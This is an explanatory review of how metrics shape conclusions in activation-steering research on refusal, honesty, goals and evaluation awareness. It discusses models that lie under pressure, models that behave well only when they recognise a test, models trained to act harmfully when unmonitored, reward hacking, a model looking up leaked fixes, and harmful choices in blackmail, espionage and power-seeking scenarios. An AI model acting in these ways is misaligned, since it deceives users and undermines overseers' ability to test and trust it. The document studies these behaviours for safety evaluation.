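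Two studies, one using Llama Guard 2 and the other StrongREJECT, found that some steering makes models easier to jailbreak. Together they are good evidence that vulnerability increases, but the size of the increase isn't comparable between them because they used different judges, attacks and vectors.

Small improvements in over-refusal are much less reliable. Measured by phrase matching, Goyal and Daumé's mean-difference vector raised compliance by 8 to 10 points on the two larger models. In *Genesis Steering*, switching from phrase matching to a judge changed the refusal rate on harmless requests by 12 points. If steering replaces some refusals with deflections, a judge that counts deflections as refusals could show a smaller gain, or none. The 32-point gain on the smaller Llama model is harder to attribute to the metric, but it doesn't show that the new answers were useful.

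## Honesty: how conclusions moved with the metric

A judge can usually tell from the reply alone whether a model refused, but to tell whether the reply is honest, the judge also needs to know what the model believes. Much of the early research on honesty steering avoided this problem by checking whether the reply was true instead.

### True statements and honest statements

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. If a model takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, answering "Sydney" is honest but false. If it has the right answer, Canberra, but says "Sydney" to please the user, the answer is both false and dishonest.

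Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and we know its belief about each one. The table shows how many answers of each kind it gives before and after steering with an invented vector:

| | States its belief | States the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is true | 40 → 50 (true statements) | 30 → 20 (false statements) |
| Belief is false | 20 → 30 (false statements) | 10 → 0 (true statements) |

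Honest answers rise from 60 to 80, but true answers stay at 50 because the model now also reports false beliefs that it used to contradict. A researcher who scored only truth would conclude that the vector has no effect.

A vector can also make the model more accurate without making it more honest. Suppose another vector makes the model reject anything that sounds like a popular belief, and the first row changes to 50 and 20, and the second to 10 and 20. True answers rise from 50 to 70, but honest answers stay at 60.

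### What TruthfulQA can show

Two influential methods from 2023, inference-time intervention and representation engineering, relied heavily on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Representation engineering is a family of methods that find directions in the activations from contrasts, such as honest and dishonest instructions, and use those directions to change the model.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that tests like TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy, although developers often present them as tests of honesty. TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose again in even larger models. Neither trend is much evidence of whether the models stated what they believed.

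TruthfulQA is somewhat more informative about steering, because adding a vector doesn't teach the model any facts. If a steered model stops claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it probably had the right answer available in some form. But the unsteered model may have just been continuing the text in the most familiar way, rather than lying. The likelihood test by Pres and colleagues, which compared truthful replies with false ones, has the same limitation.

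The vector may also have made the model generally sceptical, much as the vector against sycophancy made a model less agreeable, so the test should include true claims that sound like myths.

### How MASK tests for lies

MASK compares what a model states under pressure with what it states without pressure. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

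1. Ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral way. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, ask two indirect questions as well, to check that the answers are consistent. A consistent answer counts as the model's belief.
2. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different poverty rate.
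3. Have a language model judge convert every answer into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", or mark it as having no clear value.
4. Let a program compare the values. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the known answer is an inaccuracy.

(One of the six kinds of scenario supplies the relevant facts in the prompt, so it skips the first step.)

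Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or as lies.

MASK covers only part of what people mean by dishonesty. It excludes lies of omission. Its prompts are written so that a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, and it assumes an intention to deceive without testing for one.

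#### Two honesty scores from the same answers

Many answers are neither honest statements nor lies, because the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. The main MASK score is one minus the share of lies, so it counts all of these answers as honest. A stricter score counts only answers that clearly state the model's belief. These are some of the results for unmodified models, in percent:

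| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | 100 minus lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.5 | 21.5 | 51.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 23.5 | 57.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 55.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of all 32 models in the full results if we count lies, and the worst if we count honest statements. It rarely lies, mostly because it rarely commits to a claim that contradicts a stable belief.

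This also affects the finding that larger models lie more. Training compute and the main honesty score had a rank correlation of −0.60, but part of that came from small models without consistent beliefs. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation weakened but remained negative.

They tested two ways to make Llama 2 chat models more honest. One was a system prompt asking for honest answers. The other was LoRRA, a representation engineering method that trains a small set of added weights, so that the model's activations move towards those it has under honest instructions. The table shows the fall in lies in percentage points:

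| Model | Lies before | Fall with LoRRA | Fall with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.5% | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 24.7% | 13.1 | 8.8 |

The larger model lied less with LoRRA than with the prompt, while the smaller model lied more. Ren and colleagues report LoRRA's gains only as a fall in lies, so it may have made the models more honest or just more evasive. On the 13B model, the stricter score, which counts only honest statements, would rise from 28.7% to 41.8% if every avoided lie became an honest statement, but would stay at 28.7% if they all became evasions.

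### Why studies disagree about honesty steering

In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared honesty methods in five settings where models make statements they supposedly believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised honesty from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study. Steering worked much less well; *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that it reduced dishonesty by 15%.

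Two other studies, both using MASK, found larger gains from steering. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spread steering across all layers, with strength following a bell curve that peaks near the middle of the network. This method beat both no steering and single-layer steering on six of seven models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%.

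It's tempting to conclude that the second method works far better than the first, whose best-known result is a score of 38.0%. But the two studies don't seem to use the same score. Their unsteered results show this when set beside those of Ren and colleagues for the same models:

| Study and model | Unsteered | Steered | Honest statements in Ren and colleagues | 100 minus lies in Ren and colleagues |
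|---|---|---|---|---|
| Góral and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 38.0 | 18.8 | 76.5 |
| Góral and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 33.9 | 28.9 | 61.0 |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6 | 81.2 | 24.7 | 55.1 |

The unsteered scores from Góral and colleagues are close to the share of honest statements. The other study's score of 53.6% is close to 100% minus the share of lies, although the paper describes it as the fraction of honest answers. An evasive answer therefore probably counts as a failure in the first study and as a success in the second.

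The two scores can mislead in opposite ways. A vector that makes a model more direct could turn evasions into a mix of honest statements and lies, which would improve the score in the study by Góral and colleagues even though the model lied more. The other study's score would improve if a vector made the model vaguer, even without adding any honest statements. Both studies could rule out these errors by reporting the shares of honest statements, lies and evasions.

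The comparison with Anthropic's result has similar problems. On MASK, dishonesty fell from 46.4% to 18.8%, which is a relative fall of

$$\frac{46.4 - 18.8}{46.4} \approx 59\%$$

This is the "60%" that the paper compares with Anthropic's 15%. On the same scale, fine-tuning's rise in honesty from 27% to 65% is a 52% fall in dishonesty, which is also smaller than the 60% from steering. But these percentages aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models in different situations, and a percentage fall in lies on MASK isn't equivalent to the same fall in a model trained to deceive.

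The paper attributes its better result mainly to the data behind the vector and to a careful choice of layer. The vector came from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a specific mistake and the affected user asked about it. The model wrote an honest and a dishonest reply to each. All 80 layers were tested, and layer 26 worked best. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing both vectors on the same models with the same score.

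Góral and colleagues also found that LoRRA improved honesty less than their steering did on two models. This result and Anthropic's conclusion about fine-tuning don't really conflict, although one looks like the reverse of the other, because LoRRA trains a model to imitate certain activations, while Anthropic's fine-tuning used general honesty data.

They have more direct evidence that the way steering is applied matters, because it comes from a single set-up. Single-layer steering lowered the honesty score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 27.0% to 24.4%, and the bell curve raised it to 33.9%. On Mistral 7B, single-layer steering did better than the bell curve (40.7% against 32.9%). Researchers who tried only one method on one model could easily have concluded that honesty steering works well or that it backfires, depending on which they chose.

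They tuned their methods on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, which may have inflated the scores slightly. More importantly, their main results include no measure of the quality of the steered answers.

### The highest honesty score came with poor answers

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* does measure answer quality, and this changes which method looks best. It compares three ways of applying the same honesty direction:

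- The fixed method adds the same vector to every activation at the chosen layer.
- The target method changes only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, and moves them all to one chosen position along the honesty direction.
- The mirror method also changes only those activations, but reflects them across the boundary, so those close to it barely move.

The researchers tested all three on MASK and on their own scenarios, in which they used a malicious system prompt to tell Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests. A win rate of 50% means the answers are about equally good.

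| Method | Honesty in own scenarios (0–100) | MASK | Win rate on ordinary requests | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 50% by definition | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | about 9% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | about 9% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | about 42% | 78.9% |

The target method has the highest honesty score in both tests, but its answers to ordinary requests beat the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time. The mirror method ranks last on honesty, scoring 5.7 points lower on MASK, but its answers beat the unsteered model's about 42% of the time. Most people who wanted a usable assistant would choose the mirror method.

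The coherence score barely reflects this. It was 87 for the target method and 89 for the other two, against 95 for the unsteered model with an honest system prompt. All three therefore met the paper's requirement of at least 90% of that baseline. The coherence judge mainly rates whether the text is fluent and well organised, so a bad answer can still score well.

The answers are poor because, on this Llama model, the activations for many ordinary requests fall on the dishonest side of the boundary or close to it, so the target method makes large changes to text that had nothing to do with honesty. On Qwen3.6 27B, the same method raised the MASK score from 63.2% to 78.4% and kept MMLU accuracy within about 0.6 points of the unsteered model's. The trade-off seems to depend on the model, so a quality check on one model can't replace a check on another.

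Poor answers matter less in an audit, because only some of them need to reveal the hidden behaviour. The researchers also gave the honesty vector to an automated investigator that had to uncover behaviours hidden in specially trained models. It found 83–91% of them with the target and mirror methods, compared with 42–44% without steering.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated tasks as well. Steering then appeared to repair the model completely or only in part, depending on the score:

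| Model | MASK honesty | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

On MASK, the steered models looked more honest than the original, but at least a fifth of their answers were still misaligned, compared with none of the original's. These results support the claim that steering reduced lying in a misaligned model, but not the claim that it restored alignment.

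### Checks that don't need a judge

The researchers chose the layers and strengths in these experiments using a language model judge's scores, so they looked for measures that didn't depend on the judge, including embedding similarity. They used a separate model to turn each sentence of a steered reply into a vector and match it to the closest sentence in a reply from the model with an honest system prompt. Similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26, and the judge's scores had also pointed to layer 26.

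The other was cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the steered text is under the unsteered model with an honest system prompt. For the target and mirror methods on Llama, it was lowest near the strengths with the best judge scores. For the fixed method, it rose at higher strengths.

These checks make it less likely that the choice of layer was a quirk of the judge, but they give little evidence of how honest the replies were. "I ran the tests and they all passed" and "I ran the tests and they all failed" would probably have very similar embeddings, although only one can be honest. The cross-entropy result was also weaker on Qwen, where steered text stayed about as unlikely as text from the maliciously prompted model.

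The paper's third check was a tournament in which the model that gave the original 0–100 scores picked the better of two replies. The tournament mostly ranked the steering strengths in the same order as those scores, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the 0–100 scale. But any blind spot of that model would affect both results.

#### Honesty in a game of deception

In the game Among Us, the outcome metric is the win rate, which needs no honesty judge. Two players are impostors who have to lie to the rest of the crew to win. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

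The crew also wins more often if the impostors play badly. The paper leaves out the fixed method for this reason, and says that the other two restore honesty without measurable loss of capability. Its own results contradict this for the target method on Llama, where MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points and answers to ordinary requests got much worse. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from weaker play by the impostors.

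The mirror method's 80% is more convincing, since that method did far less damage. The crew's win rate also rose on Qwen, where the target method hardly affected capability. Still, the claim is about honesty, so the share of impostors' statements that contradict their actions in the game would be a better outcome metric. This is easy to check against the game's records.

### Facts mentioned and facts contradicted

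All of these tests artificially create the pressure to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models whose developers trained them to censor certain topics. Qwen3 models usually give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests they have the information.

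The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include, about 17 per question. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied the facts, and a second model checked them. The researchers generated ten replies to each question with every method, and a judge marked whether each reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

They score single replies by an honesty rating from 0 to 100, the percentage of facts mentioned, and the share of replies that contradict at least one fact. They also pool the ten replies, counting a fact as mentioned if more replies state it correctly than contradict it, and as a lie if more contradict it.

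Pooling can change the picture a lot. Here are three invented methods and one fact:

| Method | Replies that mention it | Replies that contradict it | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Mentioned |
| B | 6 | 4 | Mentioned |
| C | 4 | 5 | Lie |

Methods A and B both get the maximum score when replies are pooled. But with Method A, a user who asked once would have a 90% chance of not hearing the fact, and with Method B, four in ten users would hear something false. The pooled score suits an auditor who can ask many times, and the single-reply scores suit claims about what users experience.

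Longer replies mention more facts, but they also have more chances to get one wrong. If each fact has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a reply with 5 facts has a 14% chance of containing an error, and a reply with 15 facts has a 37% chance. A steering vector that only lengthened the model's replies could therefore make the model look more informative and less honest.

The methods that Casademunt and colleagues single out as most reliable are few-shot prompting (putting sample questions and truthful answers in the prompt), honesty fine-tuning, and sampling a plain continuation without the usual chat format. Steering isn't among them in either setting. Plain continuation did particularly well on facts mentioned, partly because it produced much longer text. Fine-tuning was strongest on the smaller model, where it raised the pooled share of facts mentioned from 26% to 73%.

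This agrees with Anthropic's finding that fine-tuning works better than steering, but the steering tests were fairly narrow. The researchers tried only two layers, at half and three quarters of the model's depth, and tuned on ten questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer in the MASK experiments was only a third of the way through. Layer choice may not fully explain steering's weaker results, though, because the best layer in Qwen3.6 27B was halfway through. The researchers also tried two vectors, one from a single pair of replies and one from a few hundred pairs. These performed about equally well, which is slight evidence that better data would not fix the problem.

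A higher honesty score here doesn't always mean the method taught the model anything about honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat examples also made the answers noticeably more honest, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. These methods may simply weaken the training that made the models hide information.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a similar result on the same questions. Training on data with true final answers changed the model in the same way as training on data with false ones. The matching control for an honesty vector is a vector from ordinary chat replies. If that vector brings out as many facts as the honesty vector, the effect probably doesn't depend on honesty.

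The test also measures honesty only indirectly, because it compares replies with facts from another model rather than with the censored model's own beliefs. A model loses points for omitting facts it never learned. The fine-tuning result allows a rough correction. None of the training data covered the censored topics, so the smaller model must already have known the 73% of facts it mentioned after fine-tuning. Its original 26% is therefore about 36% of the facts it demonstrably knew.

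### Checking that the model believes otherwise

The same problem is more acute in models that developers have specially trained to lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. If it now believes that the sky is green, a perfect honesty vector should leave the answer unchanged, but a test that expects "blue" would count that as a failure. Steering that changed the answer to "blue" would make the model less honest, even though the answer would be accurate.

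*Did you lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that existing models meant to lie often fail to meet the requirement that they believe their statements are false, so earlier lie-detector results, good or bad, are hard to interpret. The blog version surveys seven families of such models. Most showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, because their developers had checked only that the models produced the false statements. Cooney and colleagues then built 13 reasoning models and checked the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

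Their work concerns lie detection, but it applies equally to steering. If half of the models in a test actually believed the falsehood, the best possible honesty vector would correct only the other half. Weak steering results in trained liars could therefore be due to the models' beliefs as well as the method. Anthropic's study provides some evidence against this explanation, since its summary reports that the models could often recognise their own lies when asked separately.

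The censored models did well on this kind of test too. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, the model was almost as good as GPT-4.1-mini at spotting false answers. This result is better evidence of a hidden belief than an occasional correct reply. Asking the model whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate worked less well. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

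A trained lie detector needs checking on steered text before it is used as an outcome metric. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that such detectors barely beat a prompted language model on lies unlike those in their training data. Steered replies may well differ from that data too.

Steering can also change the beliefs that a test compares the model's statements with. Suppose an unsteered model says poverty was above 5% when asked neutrally, but says the opposite under pressure. If steering is also on during the neutral questions, the vector might change the neutral answer to match the false statement. MASK would then score the model as honest, even though the statement is still false.

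Steering that damages the model can have a similar effect. Suppose a model lies on 46 of 100 examples, and steering makes its answers to the neutral questions inconsistent on 20 of those 46. MASK doesn't count a lie when there is no consistent belief, so the share of lies falls to 26% and the honesty score rises from 54% to 74%, even though the model makes no additional honest statements. A researcher can prevent both errors by asking the neutral questions with steering off and reporting how often the steered model's answers to them differ or become inconsistent.

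## Goals and dispositions: how conclusions moved with the metric

A goal is harder to score than a trait such as formality, because one action can serve many goals. Suppose a mouse in a maze always walks to the top-right corner, and the cheese is always there. The mouse may be after the cheese or the corner. Repeating the same trial won't show which, so the researcher has to move the cheese. Similarly, a chat model that behaves well in every safety test may have good goals, or may behave well only when it recognises a test.

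To claim that steering changed a goal, a researcher therefore needs evidence from situations in which the possible goals call for different actions.

### Steering a mouse through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. They focused on the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. In about 5,200 mazes with such a square, the mouse got the cheese 71% of the time.

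The "cheese vector" is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there when added but did not keep it away when subtracted.

They also found 11 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid over the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching place. They scored this with the normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the shortest path to the target:

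$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at square $s_i$, and *t* is the number of steps. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

These scores are useful for comparing targets at different distances, but they don't give the share of runs that reach the target. For a target ten steps away, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking there without a wrong or wasted move, and 0.695 means 2.6%. But the mouse can also stand still. At a score of 0.647, it would always arrive eventually if it stood still in the remaining 35% of cases, but it might never arrive if it took wrong turns instead.

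| Score | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action probability at the decision square | The edit changed the choice between two paths | Whether the mouse arrives |
| Share of runs that reach a location | The edit redirected the mouse to that place | Whether the mouse would follow the same goal in another maze |
| Normalised path probability | The edit favoured the direct route along its whole length | How often the mouse arrives |

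The researchers removed the cheese for the path scores, so real cheese could not counteract the edit. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. The comments on an earlier blog post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), include a rough guess that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

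The result depended on both the metric and the squares where the researchers applied it. They copied the activations of the 11 channels from other mazes to test whether the channels carry anything besides the position of the cheese. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese in the other maze was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, a small difference. At the decision square, the likeliest action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. Most squares in a maze are corridors where the same step leads toward both goals, so averaging over all squares dilutes the effect.

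### Changing the goal or hiding the cheese

None of these scores can distinguish a mouse that no longer wants cheese from one that no longer sees it, but two further tests can. If the cheese vector made cheese less attractive, it should work wherever the cheese is. But Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. They also compared the steered mouse with an unmodified mouse in the same maze with the cheese removed, and the two often behaved identically.

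So subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese at one location, which is a weaker claim than "we changed the goal". It explains why adding the vector does nothing, since the mouse can already see the cheese. According to the blog post, random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the network.

A reader of the post raised the same issue about the channel edits, asking why the researchers called the channel part of the mouse's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is. One researcher replied that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. This is partly a dispute about words, but both expected that edits to beliefs wouldn't give reliable control over a smarter agent that makes complicated plans.

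### Hidden dispositions that researchers can count

Researchers can train a language model to have a hidden disposition that produces a countable action, even though language models have no decision squares. The Poser models, for example, choose a harmful option in fictional scenarios only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. In the Poser experiments, adding a steering vector led to harmful choices, but so did subtracting it. A test that only added the vector would have suggested that it controlled the disposition.

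*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a better vector for one of these models, and counts changed choices in all four combinations:

| | Model was choosing the benign option | Model was choosing the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 93.4% changed | 15.9% changed |
| Vector subtracted | 1.1% changed | 83.4% changed |

A vector that only scrambled the choice would have produced high numbers in all four cells. These results come from the best of several vectors, so they are probably slightly too high.

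Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, used Python type hints (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds) as a countable sign of evaluation awareness. They trained a model on documents saying that it writes type hints during evaluations but not in normal use, then reinforced the habit with further training. A program can count type hints without a judge. Adding a steering vector made the model write code in evaluations as it would in normal use.

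They built the vector from the original model, before it had learned the habit, so the vector can't simply encode the link between evaluations and type hints. The vector could still make code more casual in general. Steering the original model would test this, because its type hints have no trained link to evaluations.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, extended the idea beyond code. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave evaluation out of its written reasoning. They then tried to move the marker with prompts and with a vector from Hua and colleagues' method, again built on the untrained model. The table shows the percentage of replies with the marker:

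| Test prompts | No intervention | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Steering towards deployment lowered the log-odds of the marker by similar amounts on MMLU (about 3.5) and WildChat (about 3.0). But the marker rate fell by only 9% on MMLU and by 94% on WildChat, so by that measure steering seems to fail on MMLU and succeed on WildChat. The vector probably had about the same strength in both cases, and MMLU started much further from the threshold. The percentages are better for judging whether the model has stopped treating MMLU as a test, and log-odds are better for comparing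 the vector's strength across datasets.

### Does moving the marker show that the belief moved?

The evidence for using the marker as a metric is fairly good. The prompts and the vector both changed its frequency in the expected direction, even though neither had any built-in connection to the sign §. The marker also appeared more often on prompts where the original model's reasoning included a remark that the question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42).

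But the marker does not capture another kind of awareness, suspicion about the intent behind a request. When the original model had such suspicions, as it often did on safety tests, the marker was slightly less likely to appear (−0.09). On a set of scenarios where an AI agent can misbehave, the original model voiced these suspicions in 13.5% of cases, but the trained model produced the marker in only 0.2%. Telling the trained model that it was being evaluated raised this to 0.4%. Donnelly and colleagues consider these scenarios too unlike the training data, so a low marker rate there is not evidence that the model believes it is in normal use.

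The wording of the prompts also made a surprising difference. On MMLU, telling the model that this was not an evaluation cut the marker rate to 0.1%, but telling it that it was deployed left the rate at 98.3%. The researchers point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Alternatively, the model may be responding to the word "evaluation" itself.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether various directions in the activations could predict which replies would contain the marker. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reply with the marker scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The direction that steered the marker best had a median AUC of 0.485 just before the model began to reason, no better than chance. Their best probe reached 0.661, and no method was reliable.

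This suggests that the vector can push the marker up or down without being the signal that normally controls it. The steering result therefore supports the claim that the vector affects something that leads to the marker. This might be the belief or the trained rule that connects the belief to the marker. A second marker for an unrelated condition, such as a question about cooking, would help separate the two. If steering towards deployment also suppressed the cooking marker, the vector would be suppressing trained markers in general.

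### How system cards score steering against evaluation awareness

Commercial models have no such marker. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, typically report how often a judge finds an explicit mention of being tested in the model's reasoning. This rate can move in the opposite direction to the model's ability to recognise tests. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models, spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6. But when the testers asked afterwards, the share of evaluations that the model identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

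If a steering vector makes a model say less often that it is being evaluated, the model may be just as aware of the evaluation as before. Many open models also leave little to reduce. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found almost no such mentions in most of the open models it tested in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores behaviour instead. The company suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and measured the effect on behaviour in honeypots (scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave) and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested.

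It also makes the cause harder to identify. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that Anthropic steered against some of the features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing such features might make a model behave worse by undoing part of that training, regardless of any effect on its awareness of being tested. A good control would be to steer against other features that grew just as much but are unrelated to tests.

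A later Anthropic card, for Claude Mythos Preview, reports different kinds of misbehaviour separately. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card, steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. A single misalignment score would have combined these results. The pattern looks more like weaker refusals than exposed hidden goals.

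Across six steering conditions in that card, evaluation awareness and misaligned behaviour tended to rise together. If awareness were the main thing keeping the model well-behaved, we would expect misaligned behaviour to fall as awareness rose. Six conditions are too few to settle the question, and they differed in what they steered against. The answer may also depend on the model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) steered test awareness in several open models, and the effects on safety differed in size and direction.

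### Steering towards an automated grader

A related experiment changed what a model "believes" about who will grade it. The September 2026 post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B, built from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would evaluate it. The title summarises the main results, but the full set is more mixed:

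| Test | Steered towards the automated grader | Steered towards the human grader |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and corporate espionage scenarios | More harmful actions | Fewer harmful actions |
| Blackmail scenario | Slightly better behaviour | No clear effect |
| Text adventure games | More killing and power-seeking, less deception | The reverse |
| TruthfulQA | Lower score | Higher score at moderate strength |
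| Three sycophancy tests | Same or less sycophancy | More sycophancy |

(The team has less confidence in the sycophancy results.)

A researcher who had run only the blackmail and sycophancy tests could have published the opposite title.

In the School of Reward Hacks test, each task comes with a grading instruction that an answer can satisfy without being good. When steered towards the human grader, the model gave better answers but scored lower on the grading instruction. If that score had been the measure of performance, the steering would have seemed to damage the model.

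Pass rates on 100 coding tasks, scored by hidden tests, didn't differ significantly between the two steering directions. But the team had accidentally left the correct fixes in the projects' version history, and the model looked them up in 6, 11 and 15 of 100 attempts as the steering moved from the human towards the automated grader. The difference between 6 and 15 is borderline with so few attempts, but it shows how a pass rate can stay the same while the way the model passes changes.

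On the maths test, strong steering towards the human grader made the model stop putting its final answer in the required box, so an automatic check marked correct answers as wrong. The team added a judge that looked for the correct answer anywhere in the reply.

The team also asked 200 ordinary questions designed to bring out personality traits. When they steered the model towards the automated grader, a judge rated its replies as less agreeable, less open and more Machiavellian. The team takes this as evidence that the model switches to a different persona when a script grades it. They also consider a rival explanation, that the vector only gives the model information about what will earn a high score. That could explain the short answers and reward hacking, but it's less clear why a killing would earn a high score from a script.

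#### What the readers' controls changed

A reader pointed out that the prompt pairs vary two things, because the script checks whether an answer is *correct* while the person rates how *good* it is. The reader separated the two parts, steered with each one, and added a random vector of the same size. The table shows results for steering towards the human grader, then towards the automated one. The last column is the gap between the grading rule's score and the quality of the answer:

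| Vector | Murder scenario, strength 0.1 | Murder scenario, strength 0.3 | Reward-hacking gap, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 14% / 84% | 5 / 32 |
| Script or person | 72% / 72% | 32% / 74% | 8 / 30 |
| Correctness or quality | 56% / 78% | 22% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 54% / 36% | 17 / 14 |

The reader concluded that harmful actions follow the correctness part and reward hacking follows the grader's identity. The second conclusion is more secure because the random vector hardly affected the gap. For harmful actions, only the results at the lower strength are much use, and even there the reader tried just one random vector. At a strength of 0.3, the model leaked secrets 94% of the time with the random vector applied in one direction and 48% in the other, so almost any vector of that size might change the model's behaviour in these scenarios.

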